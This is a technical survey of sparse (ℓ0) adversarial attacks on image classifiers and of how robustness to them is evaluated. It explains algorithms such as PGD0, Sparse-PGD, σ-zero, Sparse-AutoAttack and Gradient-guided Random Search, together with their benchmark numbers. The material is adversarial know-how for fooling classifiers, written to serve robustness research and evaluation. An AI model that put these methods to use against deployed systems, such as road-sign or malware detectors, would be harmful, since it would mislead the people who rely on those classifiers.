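# Robust classification under sparse adversarial attacks

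## What a sparse attack may do, and how it differs from an attack of bounded size

Robust classification under sparse adversarial attacks is the machine learning problem of building a classifier that still gives the right label when an adversary changes a few parts of its input. A classifier is a function that maps an input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of a table, to one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which score every label and return the one with the highest score. Shamir (2021) recounts in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that several research groups independently discovered in 2013 that tiny perturbations of the input can make a network err. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it an attack.

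Most later work has dealt with attacks that may change every pixel of an image, as long as the change stays small. A sparse attack may change only a few pixels, words or table columns, but it may change each of them by any amount.

### Four ways to measure a change

An input is a list of d numbers, called its coordinates, where d is the dimension. An attack adds a second list, δ, to the input. Four measures of the size of δ are common, and the table gives a customary limit for each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The limits come from the models that *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) compared.

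| Measure | What it computes | Customary limit | What the limit permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 8/255 | every colour value moves by about 3% of its range |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | one value moves by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 12 | twelve values cross their whole range, or all 3,072 move by one grey level |
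| ℓ0 | the number of coordinates that change | 20 pixels | twenty pixels take any colour and the rest stay as they were |

Unlike the first three, the ℓ0 count is not a norm in the mathematical sense, although people call it one. Doubling δ doubles any norm of δ, but the number of changed coordinates stays the same.

A sparse attack has a budget k, the maximum number of coordinates that the attacker may change. The attacker can replace an input x with any x′ that differs from it in at most k coordinates. These inputs form the ℓ0 ball of radius k around x. The set of coordinates that an attack changes is called its support.

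Researchers apply this definition differently, so their numbers can be compared only once those differences are known. One difference is the unit they count. A pixel of a colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 channel values. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts channel values. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes, so their budget of 20 allows up to 60 changed values. A classifier that is robust to changes in any k pixels is also robust to changes in any k channel values, but the reverse does not necessarily hold.

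The other difference is the range of values an altered coordinate may take. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) requires every altered pixel to stay between 0 and 1, while *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) allows any real value. Some of the main theoretical claims in the field depend on this difference.

### What the attacker knows, and how to score the outcome

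In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model and compute its gradients, which measure how fast the class scores change with each input coordinate. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and each submission counts as one query. The setting is score-based if the output contains the class scores and decision-based if it contains only the top label.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. An attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative, because the classifier then mislabels the input. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reduces robust accuracy to 6.0% when it may change five pixels and to 0.1% when it may change ten.

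Robust accuracy gives only an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack might succeed on inputs where the tested one failed. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof, for one input, that no attack within a stated budget changes the prediction, and the largest budget for which the proof holds is the certified radius. The gap between the two bounds is often wide, and within it nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists.

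### Why the ℓ0 ball is hard to search

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are convex, which Zhong and Liu note helps both analysis and algorithm design, but the ℓ0 ball is not. For example, if an input has two coordinates, both 0, and the budget is one, the attacker can reach (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), because it changes both coordinates. The ℓ0 ball is a union of flat pieces, one for each possible support, that meet where their supports overlap. Its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, is much larger, which matters for verification. The usual white-box method takes a short step along the gradient and then returns to the nearest permitted point. This works well on a convex ball, but Zhong and Liu report that it tends to get stuck on the ℓ0 ball.

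A second difficulty is that even a single permitted change is large. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit, a colour value moves by at most 8/255 of its range, while a sparse attacker may move it across the whole range, about 32 times as far. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, so their predictions can be wrong for changes this large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that when one pixel changes, the true change in the margin differs from the gradient's prediction by at most λC/2, where C is the number of channels and λ measures how fast the gradient varies. This bound grows with the square of the step size, so limiting the same pixel to steps of 8/255 would make it about a thousand times smaller.

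The attacker must also choose the support. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to pick five of them. A machine that tried a million supports per second would need four weeks for one image, even if it tried only one set of new values on each support. Cinà and colleagues point out that finding the smallest successful change in the ℓ0 sense is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. Practical attacks are therefore heuristics, and when one fails, a successful change may still exist.

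### A linear classifier in numbers

None of this difficulty arises for a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks one of two labels according to the sign of the total. For example, suppose such a classifier has four coordinates that must stay between 0 and 1, and a constant of 1.2.

| Coordinate | Weight | Current value | Worst value in range | Drop in score |
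|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 1.8 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 3.0. Suppose the positive label is correct and each bounded-size attacker has a limit of ε = 0.2.

- The ℓ∞ attacker moves every coordinate by 0.2 in the harmful direction. The score falls by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, and ends at 1.0.
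- The ℓ2 attacker moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight. The drop is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, 0.2 × 5.48, or about 1.1, and the score ends at 1.9.
- The ℓ1 attacker spends everything on the coordinate with the largest weight. The drop is ε times the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the score ends at 2.2.

None of them changes the label. (The formulas assume that each coordinate has room to move; the edge of the range can only reduce the damage.)

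The sparse attacker uses the last column of the table. With k = 1, the best move is to push coordinate 2 from 0.1 to 1, which lowers the score by 2.7 to 0.3, so the label is still correct. With k = 2, the attacker also changes coordinate 3, and the total drop of 4.5 brings the score to −1.5, which gives the wrong label. Coordinate 1 has the largest weight, but the attacker leaves it alone because it is already near the harmful end of its range. In general, the worst-case score over the ℓ0 ball equals the original score minus the sum of the k largest possible drops from individual coordinates, a rule that Deng and colleagues use as a building block for verification. Because these drops add up in a linear score, sorting them is enough to find the worst case without enumerating supports. Sorting is not enough for a neural network, where the effect of changing one pixel depends on the changes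 made to the others.

The same arithmetic shows that robustness to one sort of attack need not carry over to another. If a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, while a five-pixel attack lowers it by at most 5/784, or about 0.006. If the whole weight is on one pixel, the ℓ∞ attack still lowers the score by 0.1, but the five-pixel attack can lower it by up to 1. Something similar happened in trained networks when Zhong and Liu ran a combination of strong 20-pixel attacks against public CIFAR-10 models. Models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes had clean accuracies between 85% and 92%, but only 5.3% to 6.7% under the sparse attacks. Accuracy under these attacks was 4.9% to 14.1% for models trained against ℓ2 changes, about 17% for those trained against ℓ1 changes, and 61.7% for the best model trained on sparse attacks.

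If coordinates don't have to stay between 0 and 1, changing even coordinate 4, which has the least influence in the example, can flip the prediction. Setting it to 4 lowers the score by 3.5, to −0.5. In any linear classifier, an unbounded change to a single coordinate with a non-zero weight can cause a misclassification, whatever the input and its label.

Delgosha and colleagues study data from two Gaussian clouds with equally likely labels. They state that the robust error of a linear classifier is 1/2 once k is at least 1. But under their own definition, in which the attacker knows the true label and picks the worst change, a linear classifier with at least one non-zero weight errs on every input, so its robust error is 1. A classifier that ignores the input and always gives the same answer has an error of 1/2.

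### The argument that piecewise-linear networks must be fragile

Many networks are piecewise linear. The most common building block, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU network divides the input space into a huge number of regions and acts as a linear map within each. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued from this structure, in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, that changing about m coordinates of any input should be enough to make a network with m classes output any label the attacker chooses.

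Shamir and colleagues begin with a simpler case, in which m flat boundaries cut the input space into cells. An attacker can move an input from one cell to another by finding a direction with few non-zero entries that pushes each of the m linear expressions toward its sign in the target cell, then travelling far enough along it. If the coefficients have random signs, changing a single coordinate is enough once the input dimension d exceeds about 2ᵐ. If the attacker can change two coordinates, d only needs to exceed roughly √(2ᵐ/m). For twenty boundaries and around a million cells, this reduces the required d from about a million to about 250. The two-coordinate estimate treats pairs of coordinates as independent, which is only approximately true. In simulations, the pairs available at d = 250 reached about 35% of the cells, compared with 70% under independence, and the share rose quickly with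 d.

For a network the construction runs as follows.

1. Take the input x and any input y that the network assigns to the target class. Draw the straight line from x to y and record the scores along it. Since the network is piecewise linear, they trace a path of straight segments through the m-dimensional space of scores.
2. Freeze all coordinates of x except m of them. Near x, the network now maps m free coordinates to m scores by an m × m matrix.
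3. Invert the matrix. The inverse tells how to move the free coordinates so that the scores follow the recorded path.
4. At the border of a linear region the matrix changes. Invert the new one and carry on until the scores equal those of y.

The end point differs from x in at most m coordinates, and the network gives it exactly the scores of y. It does not matter how many steps the walk took, because changing the same coordinate a thousand times still counts as one change. The argument fails for ℓ2 distance, where a thousand small steps can add up to a large one. (Shamir's paper of 2021 explains adversarial examples of small norm quite differently, by a decision boundary that clings to the thin sheet of the input space where natural images lie.)

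The walk can fail in two ways. At a border, the map on the far side may send it straight back, which Shamir and colleagues get around by letting one more coordinate change, for m + 1 in total. The steps may also keep shrinking so that the walk never arrives, and the paper leaves open whether this can be ruled out. Shamir and colleagues tested the method on a small network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Many runs failed to converge, but eventually changes to one fixed set of 11 pixels turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits. The method found no such changes with 10 pixels.

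The inversion step is questionable. Shamir and colleagues reason that a random matrix is almost never singular, but the matrices inside a network are not random, and whenever fewer than m units of some layer are active, the matrix has no inverse. Delgosha and colleagues cite the argument as showing that any piecewise-linear classifier "completely fails" against sparse attacks, but the classifier they propose is a counterexample. It multiplies coordinates by weights, sorts the products, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and sums the rest. This function is piecewise linear, yet changing k coordinates can shift the sum only by a limited amount, however extreme the new values are. Once a corrupted coordinate becomes extreme enough, its product drops out of the sum and the score stops responding to it, which leaves nothing to invert. A piecewise-linear classifier therefore does not necessarily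 fail against sparse attacks, even on unbounded inputs.

A more basic objection for images, which Shamir and colleagues raise themselves, is that the walk may leave the legal range of pixel values. They suggest that changing more pixels by smaller amounts might bring it back inside, but do not say how many more pixels this would take. Later experiments with in-range attacks had mixed results. The standard CIFAR-10 network above, which has ten classes, keeps a robust accuracy of only 6.0% when five pixels may change. This is near the prediction but does not confirm it, because five colour pixels are up to 15 coordinates, somewhat more than the 11 that the theory calls for, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task than one who must hit a chosen target. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also reports a ReLU network, trained on sparse attacks, that still labels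 58.0% of the images correctly when the attacker may change 20 pixels, or 60 coordinates, whereas Shamir and colleagues had expected adversarial training to make no difference to whether such examples exist.

That 58.0% is an upper bound, and stronger attacks may lower it. Proofs exist only for changes to fewer pixels. For one convolutional MNIST network, Deng and colleagues proved for 67 of 100 test images that no in-range change to five pixels alters the label, and for 55 that no such change to six pixels does. Neither result covers changes to eleven pixels, where the theory would start to apply. The argument seems to explain well why adversarial examples that change few coordinates are plentiful when those coordinates can take any value, but for real pixels their number seems to depend heavily on how the network was trained.

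### What ℓ1 attacks reveal about sparse ones

The ℓ1 ball is convex and therefore easier to work with than the ℓ0 ball, but robustness to ℓ1 attacks guarantees robustness to sparse attacks only if the ℓ1 limit is large enough. An ℓ1 attack can be sparse, as in the linear example, where the attacker put the entire budget on one coordinate. Any ℓ1 attack that changes k pixels or fewer is a valid sparse attack. Since a 20-pixel change moves at most 60 channel values by at most 1 each, a certificate against all ℓ1 changes of total size 60 would cover every 20-pixel attack. The customary ℓ1 limit is only 12, however, so a model can be perfectly robust at that limit and have no protection against many 20-pixel changes.

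Conversely, a successful ℓ1 attack is weak evidence that a model is vulnerable to sparse attacks, because the ℓ1 attack may not be sparse. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the total ℓ1 limit fixed and capped how far any single coordinate could move. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, some cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, with a median of 97%. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed coordinates nearly tripled. On these models, ℓ1 attacks do not need the concentrated changes that a sparse attacker relies on. The baseline is each attack's own uncapped run of 100 steps, which was not always the best attack available. In one ImageNet setting the attack did better with a cap than without, which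 could not happen if the uncapped search were perfect.

The results were less uniform for adversarially trained models. Against a transformer trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, one ℓ1 attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried, while another lost no more than 5% under a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the norm from p = 1 to p = 2 and tuned the strength of each attack until accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. By two measures of how unevenly the change is distributed, sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, not at p = 1. As they acknowledge, this is partly an artefact of the software, because p = 1 required a different algorithm. With adversarially trained models, attacks near p = 1 had to alter almost the whole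 image. Duhme and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training works especially well against sparse attacks, but that does not follow, because they never ran an attack with a limit on the number of pixels. When Zhong and Liu ran such an attack, the ℓ1-trained models in their comparison dropped from around 80% accuracy to 17%.

### Where the model fits

The sparse model suits cases in which an adversary can reach only a limited number of parts of the input but can change those parts in almost any way. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs, and Delgosha and colleagues add language processing and malware detection. Perhaps the clearest example is a controller that reads a hundred sensors, three of which an intruder has taken over. The intruder can set those three readings to any value but cannot alter the other ninety-seven.

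Most of the others fit the ℓ0 model only approximately. A sticker covers one connected patch, so a classifier that is robust to changes in the same number of pixels anywhere in the image is also robust to the sticker. But a sticker in a photograph may cover hundreds or thousands of pixels, far more than a budget of 20. Swapping a few words in a sentence changes only a few coordinates if each word position counts as one, though a real attacker has to preserve the meaning, which the ℓ0 ball does not require. Inserting a word fits badly because it shifts every later word by one position, which changes most of the coordinates. Malware authors can change a feature only if the program still works afterward.

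Fog, blur, a change of lighting, a slight rotation or heavy compression all change nearly every pixel, so robustness to sparse changes does not guarantee robustness to any of them. The model also assumes that k is small enough that the true label stays the same. With enough pixels, an attacker can draw a different digit, and a classifier that then changes its answer has not made a mistake.

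## Finding the pixels when the attacker sees the model

An attacker who can compute gradients knows how a tiny change to each pixel would move the class scores. The attacker still has to choose k pixels and a new colour for each, and these changes are large. White-box attacks differ mainly in how they use gradients to make these choices. Older attacks missed many adversarial examples that later ones found on the same networks.

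### Early attacks

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, builds the support greedily. It ranks pixels by how strongly their gradients favour a target class over the others, pushes the top-ranked pixels towards the end of their range, and repeats until the label changes or the budget runs out. It never removes a pixel from the support, even if later choices make that pixel useless. The main recent comparisons leave JSMA out, but a newer greedy attack, GreedyPixel, gives an idea of how much greedy selection weakens an attack. GreedyPixel sets pixels one at a time in an order fixed by the gradient at the clean image. In the tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, nine public CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes kept a robust accuracy of 48% to 69% under GreedyPixel with k = 20, and 3% to 12% under the attack that the paper introduces.

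SparseFool (2019) approximates the curved boundary between two classes with a flat one, looks for a sparse change that crosses it, and repeats the process if the label has not changed. The flat approximation can be badly wrong when a pixel moves across its whole range, and the method doesn't cap the number of pixels it changes. Zhong and Liu note that its success drops drastically when it has to stay within a fixed limit. On one robust MNIST network, Cinà and colleagues found that SparseFool changed a median of 469 of the 784 pixels, compared with 16 for their own attack.

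PGD0, also from 2019, does stay within the budget. It takes a gradient step on all pixels at once, keeps roughly the k largest changes and resets the rest. The reset makes it get stuck because a pixel outside the support starts from its original value at every step, so it can enter only if a single step moves it further than a pixel already in the support has moved. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, Zhong and Liu measured robust accuracies of 21% to 29% under PGD0, against 5% to 7% under a stronger combination of attacks. The gap was wider for two networks trained on PGD0's own adversarial examples, which scored 56.0% and 61.1% against PGD0 but 2.4% and 4.5% against the combination.

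### Meeting a budget or minimising the count

PGD0 is a fixed-budget attack. It is given k in advance and succeeds if it finds any misclassified example within k pixel changes, so one run measures robust accuracy at a single value of k. SparseFool is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The number of pixels it changed in each image can be used to plot the whole curve of robust accuracy against k from one run.

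Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that evaluations should report the curve, because the curves of two models can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. But much of the computation in a minimum-norm attack goes to shrinking solutions that already fit the budget. When Cinà and colleagues compared their minimum-norm attack with fixed-budget ones, they stopped it as soon as its solution fell below k.

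### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD (sPGD), the fixed-budget attack of Zhong and Liu, keeps separate records of where to change the image and what to change it to. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m. Here p holds a proposed change for every pixel, m is a mask with 1 for pixels in the support and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A mask of zeros and ones cannot move gradually, so the attack also keeps a real-valued score for each pixel and derives the mask from the scores. After a random start, each iteration does the following:

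1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + p ⊙ m.
2. Move the values in p by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them so that colours stay in range.
3. Move the scores a fixed distance along their own gradient. Strictly speaking this gradient does not exist, because the choice of the top k jumps, so the attack uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped function (the sigmoid) instead.
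4. Put the k pixels with the highest scores in the new mask.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, draw new random scores.

Step 2 has two versions. The projected gradient updates the stored colours of only the k pixels in the mask. The unprojected gradient replaces the mask with a positive weight between 0 and 1. Because the update uses only the sign of the result, it changes every pixel's stored colour.

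This matters because a pixel's score rises only if its stored colour would hurt the classifier. The projected version can't improve a harmless stored colour while the pixel is outside the mask, so that pixel has little chance of getting in before the next redraw. The unprojected version keeps improving such colours, but it uses gradients taken while those pixels were unchanged. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at exploiting a good support and the unprojected one as better at exploring. Neither was the stronger attack on every network. On the four networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, robust accuracy was 9.0% to 9.9% under the projected version and 14.6% to 15.8% under the unprojected one. On three of four networks trained against ℓ2 changes, the unprojected version lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.5 points more than the projected one.

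### σ-zero

σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, minimises the number of changed values. The ℓ0 count has no useful gradient, since it jumps by one as soon as a value moves at all. σ-zero replaces it with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all coordinates, with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can shrink a small change further and be rewarded for it.

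The attack minimises a loss plus this smooth count divided by d. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the predicted label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. The descent therefore lowers the margin until the classifier errs. After that, only the count contributes a gradient, so the perturbation shrinks until the label is correct again, and the cycle repeats.

On its own, this produces thousands of tiny, nonzero changes. After each step, σ-zero resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises slightly whenever the current image fools the classifier and falls slightly whenever it does not. Cinà and colleagues call this an adaptive projection and present all the main components as essential. Their ablation supports that for the resetting. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the smooth count alone changed a median of 3,004 of the 3,072 values, against 32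 for the full method. Adapting the threshold made little difference. With a fixed threshold, the median was still 32, and the success rate within 50 changes fell from 73.0% to 71.7%.

Compared with fixed-budget attacks, including both versions of sPGD, σ-zero had the highest or joint-highest success rate in 22 of 26 combinations of network and budget. Yet in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* it does poorly on CIFAR-10, leaving 19% to 37% of images unbroken on the nine public robust networks at k = 20. Much of this disagreement is probably due to what each comparison counts. σ-zero minimises the number of changed channel values, regardless of whether they share a pixel, so a solution with 24 changed values may touch 24 pixels and exceed a budget of 20. The comparison by Cinà and colleagues also stopped the gradient-based attacks after 1,000 steps, a tenth of the number Zhong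 and Liu use for evaluation. σ-zero looks like a good choice when the budget is in channel values but a doubtful one when it is in pixels, at least on small images. On ImageNet photographs with k = 50, it came close to the best attack on two of five networks.

### Sparse-AutoAttack and its blind spots

Because no single attack was reliable, Zhong and Liu combined three into sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which has become the standard evaluation for pixel budgets. It runs the unprojected version of sPGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, a black-box random search. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations and runs only on images that survived the previous ones. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds.

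*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reran the members separately. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for seven of the paper's settings, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column is for Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack the paper proposes as a replacement.

| Network | k | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
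| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) | 20 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse-trained (sAT) | 20 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse-trained (sTRADES) | 20 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
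| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

The two sparse-trained networks were trained on adversarial examples generated by sPGD, and sPGD fails almost completely against them. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, fools them on far more images. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. On the ImageNet transformer, sPGD does better than Sparse-RS. Each image has about 50,000 pixels, and the gradient gives some information about which ones matter, while a search without gradients wastes most of its attempts.

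An ensemble of attacks helps only if its members fail in different cases. Scionis and colleagues built theirs from minimum-norm attacks, with a fixed limit on forward and backward passes. For sparse changes, the version with the lowest limit uses 3,200 of its 4,000 passes on σ-zero. On networks not used to build it, the largest version reached 98.1% to 99.8% of the best score that the same pool of attacks could achieve. But every attack in the pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. Their CIFAR-10 networks include what appear to be the same two sparse-trained ones, and one of these ranks first for sparse robustness. The largest ensemble scored about 98% on both. On those two networks, σ-zero left 78.4% and 85.8% of images unbroken at k = 20, while GRS left 34.8% and 58.0%, so an ensemble can score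 near 100% on this index and still miss many adversarial examples.

### Every attack as a proposal and an acceptance rule

GRS, published in November 2026, starts from a description that fits both earlier attacks. Each attack keeps a support of k pixels and a colour for each, proposes a new candidate, and decides whether to accept it. sPGD proposes a gradient step and always accepts it. Sparse-RS proposes a random exchange of pixels with random extreme colours, and accepts it only if the loss improves. Combining sPGD's use of the gradient with Sparse-RS's acceptance test leaves the question of which parts of a proposal the gradient can usefully guide.

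The gradient's prediction of how a full pixel change affects the margin is off by at most λC/2, where λ limits how fast the gradient varies and C is the number of channels. This bound comes from adding up the gradient's drift along the straight path from the old colour to the new one. Adding a pixel to the attack is therefore certain to lower the margin only if the predicted drop exceeds λC/2.

For example, suppose a pixel has the colour (0.7, 0.5, 0.2) and the margin's gradient there is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1). According to the gradient, the best change is to set red to 0, green to 1 and blue to 0, which gives a predicted drop of 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.40. With three channels, the margin is guaranteed to drop only if λ is below about 0.27. The attacker can be sure that one pixel is a better choice than another only if the predicted drops for the two pixels differ by more than the sum of their error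 bounds.

Nobody knows λ for a real network, so the paper measures reliability directly. It stops a search partway, takes 64 images that the search has not yet broken, tries every single-pixel addition and removal, and compares the true effects with the predicted ones. The table shows the correlations just before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative value means the gradient points the wrong way.

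| What the gradient predicts | Nine public robust CIFAR-10 networks | Two sparse-trained networks | Four robust ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect of adding a pixel (correlation) | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Ranking of pixels to add (rank correlation) | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.24 and −0.17 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Ranking of pixels to remove (rank correlation) | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
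| Best of the eight extreme colours (share correct; chance is 12.5%) | 26% to 36% | 13% and 11% | 15% to 23% |

These numbers are low for a quantity that most white-box attacks rely on at every step. They also explain much of the disagreement between the attacks in sAA. Of the study's 12 CIFAR-10 networks, the better version of sPGD beat Sparse-RS on the five where the removal ranking's correlation was at least 0.36 and lost on the seven where it was 0.25 or less.

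### The five rules of GRS

GRS turns the measurements into five rules.

1. **Accept a move only if the true loss falls.** The predicted sizes are too unreliable to decide this, and checking costs one forward pass that the attack needs anyway.
2. **Follow the ranking of pixels to add, but loosely.** GRS draws new pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations above the average and T, the temperature, is 4. A pixel four standard deviations above average is then about 2.7 times as likely as an average one. With T = 1 it would be 55 times as likely, which is risky because the top of the ranking can be its worst part. On two robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, and adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
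3. **Follow the ranking of pixels to remove more closely, with T = 1.** On the four robust ImageNet networks, a pixel removed this way costs the attacker 35% to 37% less margin than a random one. With T = 4 the saving is only 13% to 14%.
4. **Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs indicate, and leave it there.** This needs only three signs at a single pixel, while choosing a location means comparing tens of thousands of uncertain scores.
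5. **Do not propose the same pixel again until a move succeeds.** The gradient stays the same between accepted moves, so without this rule the search would keep returning to the same few favourites.

The search starts from k random pixels with random colours. At first it swaps out 80% of the selected pixels at a time, and by the end it swaps only one or two. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

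### Results, cost and ablations

The main comparison covers 18 settings. Thirteen use CIFAR-10, with a standard network tested at k = 5 and k = 10 and eleven robust networks tested at k = 20. The other five are ImageNet networks at k = 50. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps on 1,000 or 2,000 images not used to tune GRS.

On 17 of the 18 settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single member of sAA, and either beat the full ensemble or came within one point of it. GRS was statistically significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight settings and weaker on one, the ℓ2-trained network in the table above. Some design choices came from trying nine variants on two ImageNet networks, which could have inflated the results on those two. The chosen variant improved on its predecessor by 2.3 and 2.8 points on those networks, and still improved on it by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the three ImageNet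 networks that weren't used to make the choice.

Comparisons of compute in this field usually count a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image and sAA up to 70,000, made up of 30,000 for each of the two versions of sPGD and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. sAA reaches 70,000 only on images that survive to the end, since it drops an image as soon as one of its attacks breaks it. GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than sAA on CIFAR-10, but that measurement ran all three sAA attacks on every image, which takes longer than the cascade people would actually use. A comparison at nearly equal compute is more informative. An earlier variant of GRS, run for 23,000 steps (equivalent to 69,000 forward passes), was significantly stronger than sAA on eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and weaker on one.

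In the ablations, the acceptance rule contributed most to GRS's strength. When GRS accepted every candidate, as sPGD does, the share of images left unbroken rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 9.1 to 24.0 on ImageNet. Removing rule 5 weakened the attack by 4.0 points on the sTRADES network and by 1.1 to 2.0 on three ImageNet networks, with little effect elsewhere. In the earlier variant, choosing colours at random instead of by gradient weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing locations at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3. With no gradient at all, the search was 1.3 to 5.9 points weaker on the five configurations tested. Using the gradient is a modest improvement for triple the computation per step, but it is enough to put GRS ahead of the ensemble on many networks.

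It is still unclear why GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the sTRADES network, where the gradient ranks pixels in the wrong order and picks colours no better than chance. The ablations nevertheless suggest that each use of the gradient contributes. Measuring single moves evidently does not capture everything about how a long search behaves.

### What a reported robust accuracy is worth

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. In Zhong and Liu's tests, the sTRADES network kept 88.3% accuracy under SparseFool, 86.1% under PGD0 and 61.7% under sAA. On a sample of the same test images, it kept 58.0% under GRS and 55.3% under the longer run of the earlier variant.

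Another experiment by Zhong and Liu implies that even that last figure is too high. They extended sPGD and Sparse-RS so that the mask selects small square patches instead of single pixels. Two patches of 3 × 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, so every such attack is also an allowed 20-pixel attack, and the best 20-pixel attack must do at least as much damage. The patch attacks cut accuracy to 46.7% on what appears to be the same network (the clean accuracy of 89.8% matches). The gap is far larger on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where a sparse-trained network scored 61.2% against sAA with k = 200 but only 10.0% against two patches of 10 × 10 pixels, which cover at most 200 pixels.

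Zhong and Liu take these results as a sign that training on scattered pixels does not protect against kinds of perturbation unseen in training. That may be part of the explanation, but the unrestricted attack also failed to find these patches, which lie inside the ℓ0 ball it was supposed to search. Perhaps neighbouring pixels reinforce each other in a convolutional network, and an attack that scatters its pixels detects little of this effect until most of a patch is in place. Whatever the reason, true robust accuracy cannot be much above 47% for the CIFAR-10 network at k = 20, or much above 10% for the ImageNet network at k = 200.

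The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. At k = 20, the ℓ∞-trained network in the table has higher robust accuracy than the ℓ2-trained one under sAA (6.3% against 4.7%) but lower under GRS (4.6% against 6.4%). If an image counts as broken when either attack breaks it, the two networks are nearly equal, at 3.8% and 3.9%.

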